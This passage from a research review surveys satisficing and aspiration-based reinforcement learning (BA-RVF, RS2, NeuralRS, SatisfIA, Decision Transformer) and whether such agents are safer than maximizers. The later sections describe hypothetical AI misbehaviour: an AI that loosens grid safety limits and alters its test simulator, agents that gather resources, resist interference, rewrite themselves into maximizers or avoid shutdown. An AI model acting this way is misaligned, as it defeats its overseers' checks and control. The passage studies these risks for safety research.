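### Satisficing with uncertain action values

Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues (2024), in *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both steps by dropping the model of the environment. Their agent represents its uncertainty about the optimal action values directly. They build on the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network so the agent can estimate values for states it has never seen.

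The agent's network takes a random vector as an extra input. Each vector produces a different set of action values, and the spread among these sets represents the agent's uncertainty. An existing method, randomized value functions (RVF), draws one set at the start of each episode and always takes the action with the highest value in that set. The satisficing version, BA-RVF, draws further sets at every step and computes how far each action's value falls below the highest value in each set. It then runs the same calculation as BLASTS, with action values in place of the arms' rewards. The designer again sets β, the weight on performance relative to information, and with a very large β the agent behaves like RVF.

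Arumugam and colleagues tested BA-RVF in two grid worlds where the agent sees only the squares near it. One is a 16-by-16 room with a single goal, and the other is a corridor where more distant goals give larger rewards. They trained BA-RVF, RVF and DQN for 100,000 frames each, with eight runs in the room and three in the corridor. In a third task, ConfluenceSwim, the agent can swim up any of three rivers, and the river with the strongest current leads to the largest reward.

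Changing β had the intended effect. In ConfluenceSwim, some values led the agent to settle for the smaller reward at the end of an easier river. One value produced optimal behaviour sooner than RVF did, as some values had done for BLASTS in bandits. But a suitable β is hard to predict. In a preliminary search over powers of ten, BA-RVF first outperformed RVF at β = 100 in the corridor and 1,000,000 in the room. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must tune β for each problem, which uses some of the experience that satisficing is supposed to save.

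Part of the difficulty is that β applies to one action at a time, and small losses add up. An agent that gives up 0.1 reward at each of 100 steps can lose 10 over the episode. A designer who knows how much total reward the agent can give up still doesn't know what β to use.

The method also depends on good uncertainty estimates. If every set of values ranks the same wrong action highest, that action appears to have no shortfall and takes no information to identify, so BA-RVF will choose it for any β above zero without testing the alternatives. RVF would make the same mistake. To reduce this risk, Arumugam and colleagues tuned two settings that control the spread of the estimates, with one run per combination. In a small grid world, a designer can check such settings by seeing whether the agent finds the goal. In a task where nobody knows the best achievable return, it is much harder to tell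 whether an agent stopped exploring because it had learned enough or because it was overconfident.

### Replacing visit counts

Risk-sensitive satisficing (RS) needs no probability distribution over values, but it needs a count of how many times the agent has chosen each action. These counts are easy to record in a bandit. In a task with continuous states, such as balancing a pole, the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1.

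*Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi, 2024) estimates the counts from similar states. Its method, RS2 (Regional Stochastic Risk-sensitive Satisficing), chooses actions for a DQN. For each action, RS2 stores three centroids, which are running averages of the network's internal representations of states where the agent took that action. When the agent reaches a new state, RS2 compares the network's representation of it with these centroids. An action gets a high reliability if the agent has chosen it often and its centroids are close to the current state. This reliability replaces the arm's share of pulls in the RS score.

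The result is only a rough count. At each update, RS2 multiplies the old counts by 0.9, so a choice made seven updates ago has less than half the weight of the latest one. The network's representations also change during training, so a centroid built from old representations may no longer be near the states it came from. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's guarantee that RS eventually chooses only satisfactory arms requires true counts and a fixed success rate for each arm, so it doesn't apply to RS2.

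*Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (Ito, Takahashi and Kono, 2025) compares several substitutes for counts in a simpler setting, where the learner sees a list of features before each choice but its actions don't affect what comes next. The paper's algorithm, NeuralRS, uses a neural network to predict each action's reward from the features, subtracts the aspiration level and multiplies the result by the action's reliability.

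The experiments used two datasets. The first was artificial, with 64 features, four actions and average rewards that depended linearly on the features. The second, Statlog-Shuttle, contains sensor readings from a space shuttle, which the learner had to sort into normal and abnormal states. About 80% of the readings belong to one class. Each result is an average over 100 runs of 10,000 steps. On both datasets, the best way to estimate reliability was to look up the most similar past cases and check which actions the learner had chosen in them. Estimates based on centroids did worse but took less computation. Using each action's overall share of past choices, without considering the features, worked well on the artificial data and poorly on the shuttle data. Estimates based on the network's own output probabilities did worst on both, probably because those outputs are unstable early in training.

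NeuralRS had lower regret on both datasets than linear and neural versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. It also beat an earlier linear version of RS, by a wide margin on the shuttle data. However, Ito and colleagues chose the reliability measure by its performance in their own tests, which favours NeuralRS somewhat. The best measure may also be hard to use in long runs, because the learner must store past cases and search them at each step. RS2 uses centroids instead, which are less demanding.

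Ito and colleagues list a single aspiration level, 0.65, for these experiments, so the results don't show how sensitive NeuralRS is to that choice. The choice may matter little on the shuttle data. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, any level well inside that range separates good actions from bad ones once the network predicts accurately. Most tasks don't have such a wide gap between the best action and the rest.

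### Turning one target into a level for every state

NeuralRS can use the same level in every round because each choice stands alone. In a many-step task, the designer usually has a target for the whole episode, and the reward an agent still needs depends on where it is and what it has already earned. RS2 computes a level for each state s from the overall target G:

$$S(s) = wG + (1-w)\max_a Q(s,a), \qquad w = \min\left\{\max\left\{\frac{G-\bar V}{G},\,0\right\},\,1\right\}.$$

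Here V̄ is the agent's average return over the last 100 episodes. If the target is 195 and V̄ is 39, w is 0.8. In a state where the best action value is 50, the level is 0.8 × 195 + 0.2 × 50 = 166. Every action's value is below that level, so the agent explores. If V̄ rises to 156, w drops to 0.2 and the level in the same state drops to 79.

While every action is below the aspiration level, RS2 chooses at random but favours actions with smaller shortfalls. Suppose two actions fall short by 1 and 3 and have equal reliability. The intended ratio of their probabilities is 3 to 1, and RS2's formula gives the first action a probability of about 73%. If the agent then chooses the first action several times in a row, that action's reliability rises and the other action becomes more likely to be chosen.

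The formula for the level doesn't include reward the agent has already earned in the current episode. If the agent has 190 of the 195 it needs, it should be satisfied with any action that will bring in 5 more, but with w = 0.8 the level is at least 156. Tsuboya and colleagues intended the level to move towards the best action value as an episode progresses, but w depends only on past episodes. The agent could subtract each reward from the target, as some agents that aim for an exact total do. It would then have to treat the remaining amount as part of the state, which gives the network more to learn.

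Once the average return reaches the target, w is zero and the level equals the highest action value in each state. RS2 then gives the top score to the action with the highest estimated value, even if several others would also meet the target. The target therefore controls how much the agent explores, but the agent still prefers actions with higher estimated value.

Tsuboya and colleagues compared RS2 with two baselines, averaging results over 100 simulations. One was an ordinary DQN that sometimes takes random actions. The other added random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 200 steps. RS2 had higher returns than both baselines throughout and improved especially fast in the early episodes.

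The other task, Pyramid, is a branching maze with about 140 states, 49 of which are endpoints. Only one endpoint gives a reward. RS2 had high returns when the rewarded endpoint was easy to reach, and it outperformed both baselines when the endpoint was hard to reach. In the hard case, its average return reached 0.8 by episode 100,000, and the agent with RND took about twice as long to reach a similar return. RS2 explored distant endpoints widely for the first 50,000 episodes and then quickly narrowed its search, whereas the agent with RND didn't narrow its search even after its returns had caught up. Tsuboya and colleagues suggest that RND helped little because the maze is small and its states soon become familiar.

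The targets were 195 out of a possible 200 in CartPole and the maximum of 1 in Pyramid, so these experiments tested whether a demanding target helps an agent learn near-optimal behaviour faster. They didn't test whether an agent with a modest target explores less, or what happens when the target is unreachable. An unreachable target would keep w above zero, so the agent would keep exploring however good its policy became.

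CartPole, whose state consists of four numbers, is the largest many-step task in these neural studies where a satisficing agent clearly outperformed a standard learner. BA-RVF also outperformed RVF in the 16-by-16 room, but only at β = 1,000,000. In ConfluenceSwim, Arumugam and colleagues treat that value as equivalent to ordinary RVF, so the gain may have had little to do with satisficing. They describe their grid worlds as unit tests and leave larger experiments to future work. Tsuboya and colleagues mention that DQN had matched or exceeded human play in about half of the Atari games it attempted, but neither study tested its satisficing agent on one.

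## Designing an agent to hit a target value instead of the highest one

Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads the SatisfIA project, which designs agents that, unlike RS2, do not prefer actions with higher estimated value. In the project's basic design, the user specifies a number and the agent must make the expected total equal to it.

The project avoids the word "reward" because the quantity the agent tracks may be something nobody wants more of, such as the global temperature or a client's weight. One of the project's examples is a household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve. If the household has x apples left, its robot's target for the next shopping trip is 21 + (5 − x). With eight apples left, the robot should buy 18 on average.

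The SatisfIA project distinguishes aiming for a target value from satisficing. A satisficer has an objective where more is better but stops before reaching the maximum, so in the project's view it doesn't deal with Goodhart's law.

### From a target to an action

Suppose the agent makes a single decision between actions worth 2 and 10, and the target is 5. It can meet the target by choosing the action worth 10 with probability

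$$p = \frac{5-2}{10-2} = 0.375,$$

because 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 10 = 5. A target of 12 is infeasible, since no mixture of the two actions averages more than 10.

In a task with several steps, the agent also needs to know how much its later choices can add. It therefore starts with a model of its environment and works backwards from the end of the task, computing the highest and lowest expected totals that it could still achieve:

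$$\overline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta+\overline{V}(s')\right],\qquad \overline{V}(s)=\max_a \overline{Q}(s,a),$$

$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\delta+\underline{V}(s')\right],\qquad \underline{V}(s)=\min_a \underline{Q}(s,a).$$

Here δ is the amount added in the current step, and both versions of V are zero when the task ends. The two values of V are the endpoints of the state's feasible interval, and the two values of Q are the endpoints of the action's. Some policy meets the target if and only if the target lies in the starting state's feasible interval.

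A crude agent can meet any feasible target on average by tossing one weighted coin at the start to decide whether to maximize or minimize the total throughout. But if the task were to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level, this agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

The project's algorithm looks for less extreme ways to meet the target. In each state, it does the following:

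1. For each action, it sets an action target, which is the value in the action's feasible interval closest to the current target.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
4. It carries out the chosen action and observes the next state.
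5. It gives the next state a target at the same relative position in that state's feasible interval as the action target had in the action's interval.

In one of the project's examples, a robot at home can walk to the market, take a bus or stay where it is. If it walks, it always arrives. The bus gets there before closing time only two-thirds of the time. At the market, the robot buys one or two packs of three apples. If the target is 2.5 apples, the first step gives these values:

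| Action | Feasible interval | Action target |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

If the robot picks walking and staying at home as its two candidates, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack. If the bus is one of the candidates, the robot always takes it, since the bus's target is 2.5. That target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the bus arrives in time, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. The robot then buys one pack with probability 0.75 and two with probability 0.25. The higher target makes up for the trips on which the robot comes home with nothing, because two-thirds of 3.75 is 2.5.

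The project proved that the expected total exactly equals the agent's target if the target is feasible and the model's predictions are correct. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. Step 3 makes the action targets average out to the state's target, and step 5 makes the next states' targets, plus the amounts added on the way, average out to the action's target. The proof assumes that the number of states is finite and that the agent can never return to an earlier one. Including the time in each state's description ensures the second condition.

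The guarantee doesn't hold if the model is wrong. If the bus is late half the time, the same robot brings home 1.875 apples on average. If the action with a modeled value of 10 is really worth 30, an agent with a target of 5 gets an average of 12.5. Step 5 also doesn't account for how much the agent has collected, so if a merchant gives the robot fewer apples than the model predicted, the robot doesn't make up the difference later.

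### What an expected total can hide

An agent that aims for an average of 5 by mixing actions worth 2 and 10 misses 5 every time, getting 10 in more than a third of cases and 2 in the rest. This may not matter to a household that buys apples every week, because the errors tend to average out. It matters much more when the agent chooses a drug dose or changes the climate.

Setting each action's target as close as possible to the current one helps limit the variation. Suppose the robot can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and its target is one. If it buys nothing on the first day, it keeps a target of one and buys an apple on the second, so it always ends up with exactly one. The project also considered using relative positions in step 1, as in step 5. The robot would then toss a coin each day, and end up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples another quarter.

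But an action whose feasible interval doesn't include the current target gets a target at one end of its interval. If the agent takes that action, it has to maximize or minimize from then on. For example, the robot that walks to the market with a target of 3 has to buy as little as possible.

The agent can reduce the variation further by choosing actions whose targets are close to the current one. If a third action were worth exactly 5, the agent could choose it every time. Heitzig's team decided against always minimizing the variation, partly because this might leave the agent too few actions to choose from based on safety. Many members also suspected that some randomness makes an agent safer.

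A task may not need an exact average, so the project also allows target ranges. With a range of 4 to 6, the agent can choose the action worth 10 with any probability from 0.25 to 0.5. The algorithm works as before, except that each action and each later state has a range instead of a single number. An action's range is never wider than the current one, so the expected total ends up within the original range wherever the later totals fall within their own ranges.

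A range that extends up to the highest achievable total is equivalent to a satisficer's minimum level. With actions worth 2 and 10, for example, a range of 5 to 10 means "at least 5". Dima and colleagues point out that an agent that starts with such a range may not remain a satisficer, because the range can shrink during the task. In a later state, the top of the range may be below the highest total still achievable, and the agent then has to avoid maximizing.

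### Using the remaining freedom for safety

Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximizes a given total, but many policies meet a target. In step 2, the agent may choose any pair of actions with targets on either side of the current target. The project uses this freedom to favour actions that seem safer by general criteria, such as how extreme an action is or how much it could disrupt the environment.

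The simplest criteria didn't work as Heitzig's team had hoped. In one example, a robot has seven days to gain 14 apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day. The team tried two measures of how extreme an action is, and then their sum:

| What the robot tries to do | Apples harvested each day |
|---|---|
| Keep its target near the middle of the action's feasible interval | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
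| Keep the day's harvest moderate | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Minimize the sum of the two measures | 6, 4, 2, 1, then 0 or 1 until it has 14 |

The robot could have harvested two apples every day, but each criterion led it to harvest the maximum on at least one day. The team blamed this on the criteria looking only one step ahead.

Dima and colleagues therefore propose criteria that take later steps into account. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. In bits, it is

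$$H(s)=\log_2\sum_a 2^{H(s,a)},$$

where H(s, a) is the largest expected unpredictability after action a, including the randomness of the environment's response. If the agent can choose among eight outcomes, each of which is certain once chosen, the potential is three bits.

Disordering potential doesn't distinguish harmless outcomes from harmful ones. A robot that can press any one of a thousand harmless switches has a potential of about ten bits, while a robot that can only choose whether to start a fire has a potential of one bit.

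Another criterion is how far the agent's behaviour departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. This requires a suitable default, and the agent would also tend to copy the default's flaws.

Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any of these criteria, because a safety score can be misspecified like any other objective. Instead, their agent picks candidate actions at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as an action's combined score gets worse, so it usually favors actions that look safer but sometimes picks others. Dima and colleagues compare this with quantilizers, which also rely on randomness for safety. Whether such agents are safer is disputed.

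### Meeting several targets at once

A shopper usually cares about the price as well as the number of apples. The 2024 paper by Dima and colleagues extends the algorithm to any number d of measurements. The target becomes a region in d-dimensional space, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most ten euros. The region must be convex, meaning any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable.

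With one measurement, the feasible totals form an interval, which the agent can store as two numbers. With two, they form a polygon that may have many corners. Dima and colleagues replace the polygon with a triangle inside it. The triangle's corners are the expected totals of three reference policies. For d measurements, they use d + 1 reference policies, and the triangle becomes a simplex, its equivalent in d dimensions.

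Suppose one reference policy buys nothing, a second buys ten apples at the market for 6 euros, and a third has ten apples delivered for 14 euros. The triangle with these three outcomes as its corners contains every average outcome that the agent can achieve by mixing the policies. For instance, it can get an average of five apples for an average of 4 euros by using the three policies with probabilities 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125.

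The agent doesn't have to commit to one of these policies at the start. It uses the triangle to check which targets remain feasible, and chooses its actions one at a time:

1. For each corner of the current state's triangle, it picks an action that leads in that direction from the current target. It also picks one action freely from the full set.
2. It moves a copy of the target region into each of these actions' own triangles, shrinking the copy if it doesn't fit.
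3. It finds probabilities that keep the mixture of these copies inside the current target region, while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
4. It carries out one of the actions and translates that action's target region into the next state's triangle, again shrinking it if necessary.

Step 3 always has a solution because the centre of the target region lies inside the triangle, which lets the agent balance movements towards the three corners against one another. Maximizing the probability of the freely chosen action gives the safety criteria as much influence as possible. The designer can also make the region shrink gradually, so that the agent doesn't use up all its freedom in the first few steps.

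The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, the time per decision doesn't depend on the number of states. It is proportional to the number of actions and, if the target region is a simplex, grows with the fourth power of the number of measurements, d, so doubling d can multiply the time by 16. This is efficient for a planner, but realistic tasks can have an enormous number of states, which makes the preparation slow.

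Suitable reference policies exist for every feasible target, but Dima and colleagues find them with a heuristic search and couldn't prove how long it takes. They tested the search in random environments with ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results per action. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measurements, d, from 1 to 8. On average, the search tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies for every value of d, so fewer than 17 for eight measurements.

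The other experiment was a single run on a five-by-five grid, where each square had two random values and the agent made ten moves. The target region shrank smoothly to a point inside the original region. These tests show that the method can work in small environments, but they didn't measure whether the safety criteria prevent harm. The Python code is public as the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Code for ADT2024 paper* (2024).

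A measurement can also record whether an event happens, and its expected value is then the event's probability. A designer could require at least a 90% chance of delivering a parcel and at most a 1% chance of breaking anything. Such requirements can limit outcomes that an average can hide. In the example with actions worth 2 and 10, the designer might allow at most a 5% chance of a total above 6. The average could then be at most 2.4, so the agent would find before acting that it can't meet both this limit and a target of 5.

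### Aspiration-based Q-learning

All these algorithms require a model of the environment. The project had tried to do without one in 2023, when a researcher on a two-month internship under Heitzig modified Q-learning so that an agent could learn from experience to hit a target.

Standard Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest action value in the next state. The simplest modification uses a value between the lowest and the highest, so the agent learns from

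$$r+\gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\min_{a'}Q(s',a')+\lambda\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

With λ = 1, this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent minimizes its reward. In a bandit with arms worth 2 and 10, λ = 0.375 gives an average reward of 5, and every other target between 2 and 10 has its own λ.

In a task with several steps, λ also affects which states the agent reaches, so its effect on the total is harder to predict. In one small example, the expected total is 20λ², so halving λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces it from 20 to 5. A designer who wants a particular total therefore can't tell in advance which λ to use.

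Another approach is to subtract each reward from the target as it arrives, but the remaining target may then be impossible to meet. Suppose the target is 10 and the first step gives either 15 or 1, with equal probability. After getting 1, the agent can earn the other 9. After getting 15, it would need to lose 5, which may not be possible. If the best it can do is earn nothing more, its total averages 12.5 over the two outcomes.

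In theory, rescaling the target at each step, as the planner does, solves this problem, but in the experiments it worked less well than subtraction because it requires accurate action values. An ordinary Q-learner only has to rank the actions correctly. If two actions are worth 2 and 10 but the learner estimates them at 1 and 5, a maximizer still chooses the better one. An agent with a target of 5 also chooses that action every time, because it believes the action is worth exactly 5, and gets 10 instead of 5.

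A deep version, based on DQN, behaved similarly when it played a bandit for several rounds per episode. Its estimates were too low early in training, so it chose the best arms whatever its target was and collected too much reward. It then learned to avoid rewards late in each episode, and its average gradually approached the target.

Errors did less harm in the bandit because the agent's choices affected only its rewards. In harder environments, its choices also determined which states it visited and could learn about. The rescaling method had to learn three sets of values, each dependent on the others and on the agent's changing policy. Early errors led to poor strategies, and the agent could get stuck with one when exploration ended.

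A later version trained two networks separately, one with a low λ and one with a high λ, and used their values as the limits for rescaling. This also let the user change the target without retraining the networks. After 100,000 steps in the repeated bandit and a small boat-racing game, both networks' policies had settled, but their value estimates were still too low. After a million steps, the estimates were accurate enough for rescaling to work as well as subtraction.

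The method still performed poorly in an empty room with an exit. The internship report suggests, but does not test, that the two networks had learned about different states. The network with the low λ mostly kept the agent in one corner, while the other sent it towards the exit. An agent with a moderate target might need values from both networks in states where only one was accurate.

The project switched to planning partly because of these difficulties, and partly because of discussions with other researchers and proposals for AI systems that are safe by design. Dima and colleagues later reported that preliminary experiments with learned reference policies were promising for a single measurement.

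### Asking a trained policy for a particular return

A network can also learn to produce a requested return by imitating past episodes. Schmidhuber proposed this approach, called upside-down reinforcement learning, in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). The network takes the current state, a desired return and a time limit as inputs, and learns which actions led to such returns in the past, without having to find the best action.

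The Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies the same idea to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It is trained on sequences of states, actions and the total reward still to come. The user then enters a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the episode proceeds. In some tasks, including the video game Pong, the returns it achieved closely matched those requested.

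This works less well when outcomes are random. For a request R, the network learns to choose actions with probabilities

$$P(a\mid s,R)\propto P(a\mid s)\,P(R\mid s,a),$$

where P(a | s) is how often the training data contain action a in that state. Suppose action A pays 5 half the time and 1 otherwise, while action B always pays 4. Every past episode with a return of 5 used A, so a network that receives a request for 5 will choose A. It then gets 3 on average, although B would have come closer to the request. The network has treated good luck as a result of the action.

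SatisfIA's planner would compute a feasible interval of 3 to 4 and reject the request for 5. For a target of 3.5, it would choose A and B with equal probability. The imitating network has no episode with a return of 3.5 to learn from. Subtracting rewards as they arrive can also leave the Decision Transformer with a target it can't reach, as it did with the aspiration-based Q-learner. But the network doesn't need a model of the environment and can learn from recorded data alone.

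*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) addressed the problem with random outcomes by changing the labels in the training data. Its method, ESPER, groups episodes in a way that ignores the environment's randomness and labels each episode with its group's average return. In the example, every episode that used A would get the label 3, whether it paid 5 or 1. A request for 3 would then lead to A, which pays 3 on average. In tests that included the puzzle game 2048 and Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, ESPER matched requested returns much better than a network trained on the original returns.

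Other researchers studied when these methods find the best policy rather than whether they hit a moderate target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) proved that imitation based on returns can find the best policy under certain conditions, including nearly deterministic outcomes. Štrupl and colleagues (2022) showed that upside-down reinforcement learning can diverge when outcomes are random.

Dima and colleagues also consider a single requested return too restrictive for many tasks. SatisfIA's designers assume that the rule for choosing actions should be written explicitly and kept separate from the world model. They can then prove properties of the rule, which is much harder if it is hidden inside a large trained network.

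### SatisfIA since 2024

The project has published little about aspiration-based agents since its 2024 paper, apart from a slightly corrected version in February 2025. The last post in the project's series appeared in July 2024, according to Heitzig's list of posts. An earlier post, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, sketched the method for several measurements and a way to divide complex tasks into levels. For example, a household robot might decide at the upper level to buy six apples from a certain merchant, then pass this to the lower level as a target. The 2024 paper developed the method for several measurements but mentioned the division into levels only briefly.

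In the newer *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham instead propose an AI system that tries to preserve and increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they may have. A person who can choose any of k goals and be sure of achieving it has log₂ k bits of power. Goals the person is less sure of achieving count for less. The system adds up power across people and over time, giving extra weight to people with little power.

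This is a partial return to maximization. SatisfIA's working hypotheses rule out maximizing any function of the state of the world, and human power is such a function. Heitzig and Potham limit the risk by maximizing it only "softly", with action probabilities

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\left(-Q(s,a)\right)^{-\beta},$$

where the values Q are always negative. If two actions have values of −1 and −2, the system chooses the better one twice as often when β = 1 and 32 times as often when β = 5.

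The follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), by Heitzig and Potham, derives much of this objective from explicit axioms. It again assumes the system has a model of the world, and leaves large-scale estimation and empirical tests to a companion paper.

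## Checking whether a satisficing agent is safer than a maximizer

The safety case for satisficing is based on Goodhart's law. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that optimizing a proxy at first improves the thing we care about, but that more optimization power makes any mismatch between the two more dangerous. Whether an agent should stop optimizing early depends on how the proxy differs from what we care about.

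Suppose an option's proxy score U is its true value V plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution. On average, half of any score is then error:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

An agent that accepts an option with a score of 1 can expect a true value of 0.5. An agent that takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 options can expect a score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The maximizer's score overstates the true value by more (2.3 instead of 0.5), but the maximizer still does far better on average. No other option has a higher expected value than the one it chose, so with errors like these, satisficing only loses value.

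### When the highest score is a bad sign

The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. As a simple approximation, let 1% of options have a loophole that raises the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 100. Among 1,000 options, about ten have loopholes, and the highest score is usually around 150. Almost all of that score is error, so the winner's expected true value is only about 0.03. With standard Cauchy errors, which have a much heavier tail, the expected true value at a very high score u is about 2/u, so it falls as the score rises.

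In both cases, the maximizer ends up with something close to an average option. To get a disaster, we also have to assume that the options with misleadingly high scores are harmful. In the last column of this table, the scores are the same but every loophole option has a true value of −100.

| How the agent chooses | Normal errors | 1% of options have loopholes | Loophole options are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
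| Any option at random | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| First option that scores at least 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | −1.1 |
| First option that scores at least 5 | 2.7 | 0.12 | −96 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.03 | −99 |

The satisficer with a level of 1 avoids nearly all of the maximizer's harm, although it does slightly worse than random choice. With a level of 5, it is almost as dangerous as the maximizer, because ordinary options hardly ever score that high, and 96% of the options that reach 5 have loopholes. A designer who doesn't know the score above which most options have loopholes can't tell which of these two satisficers they have built.

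Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study when maximizing a proxy ends in disaster. In their model, random behaviour is harmless because serious damage takes skill. An untrained robot, for example, just falls over. They prove that an agent that maximizes a fixed measure of outcomes can avoid catastrophe only if the measure contains enough information about the designer's true reward:

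$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; d\!\left(V^\dagger,\ \bar V+\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\right).$$

Here V† is the value below which performance counts as catastrophic, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes an unrelated objective. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are its two arguments, and p is the best chance a capable agent has, on average, of bringing about any particular outcome. If the arguments of d are 0.5 and 0.01 and p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits.

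That is less than a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues expect real tasks to need far more. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them because most will be unattainable. The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn from one disaster that a similar one would also be bad. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to help enough, but their argument for this is informal.

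### Indifference and the search for certainty

An aspiration level doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent chooses, even in a setting where maximizing is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues describe an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator that tests its code. If the designer instead asked for at most ten outages a year, the system could meet the target either by maintaining the software carefully or by loosening the limits.

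The plans a satisficer accepts can include absurd gambles. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), one reader points out that an agent content with an expected total of at least nine paperclips would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, since the expected number is ten. Requiring an expected total of exactly nine wouldn't exclude such gambles either, because a slightly smaller prize would meet that target.

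One option is to choose at random among the acceptable plans, as the satisficers in the table do. This makes a harmful plan unlikely only if such plans are a small share of those that meet the aspiration level. Another option is to prefer the plan that takes the least effort, but loosening a safety limit may take less effort than maintaining a grid.

A designer could also reward the agent for the probability of reaching S, as Reverdy and Leonard do in their bandit problem. The agent would then reject the paperclip gamble and make nine paperclips, but it would now be maximizing that probability. If it is 99% sure that it has made enough paperclips, another camera might raise its confidence to 99.9%, and a second to 99.99%. The gains shrink, but nothing else increases its reward, so it has a reason to keep acquiring equipment and to prevent anyone from interfering. Capping the reward at S has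 the same effect, and Armstrong describes such an agent as obsessively counting its paperclips.

One fix is to set a second threshold, on the probability itself. An agent that needs only 99% confidence can stop there, like the robust satisficer that Reverdy and colleagues designed. But it is then indifferent again among all the plans that give it 99% confidence, including reckless ones. Penalizing the agent for the resources it uses would give it a reason to stop and a way to rank those plans, provided the penalty covers every resource that matters.

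### Becoming or building a maximizer

Armstrong's main argument concerns satisficers that can modify themselves. An agent that maximizes U achieves an expected U at least as high as it would by satisficing. A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its aspiration level could therefore turn itself into a maximizer and leave the plan to its new self. If rewriting its own code is easy, this may be the simplest way to reach that level. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their programming rules out every variant of this self-modification.

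A commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which a satisficer can succeed only by rewriting itself. Sally is a satisficer with a level of nine paperclips, and she is about to face a coin toss on a game show. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can turn them down to get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her level. A maximizer would wait for the ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can reach her level only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

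The example depends on Sally judging each offer separately. If she committed to a whole strategy in advance, she could plan to refuse the first offer. SatisfIA's planner would refuse it without changing its code. Its feasible interval before the toss is 8.5 to 9, so a target of 9 is at the top. After a win, the planner moves the target to the same relative position between 9 and 10, which is 10. This removes the reason to rewrite its code, but the agent still behaves like a maximizer here because the target is the highest total it can achieve. With a target of 8.75, it would take nine or ten paperclips with equal probability.

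Armstrong's inequality shows that a maximizer would do at least as well by the satisficer's measure, but not that the satisficer will choose to become one. If the satisficer can already reach its aspiration level, becoming a maximizer is one of many acceptable plans, and whether it does so depends on its rule for choosing among them.

The same applies to building a maximizer as a helper, which could continue to gather resources after the satisficer has met its target. An upper limit on the agent's target gives some protection, because a helper that made too many paperclips would violate the limit. But if the limit applies only to the expected total, the agent could switch on a powerful helper with a small probability and do nothing otherwise. The SatisfIA project considered adding a rule against causing other agents to maximize, but left it out of scope.

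### Keeping options open

A satisficer might avoid being shut down even if it never becomes a maximizer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and a satisficer with a threshold of S = 3 picks at random between the two worth at least 3.

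There are six ways to assign the utilities. In two of them, the ghost is worth 0, so the satisficer always goes for the fruit. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit are acceptable, so it survives half the time. Its average chance of survival is

$$\frac{2\times 1 + 4\times \tfrac12}{6}=\frac23.$$

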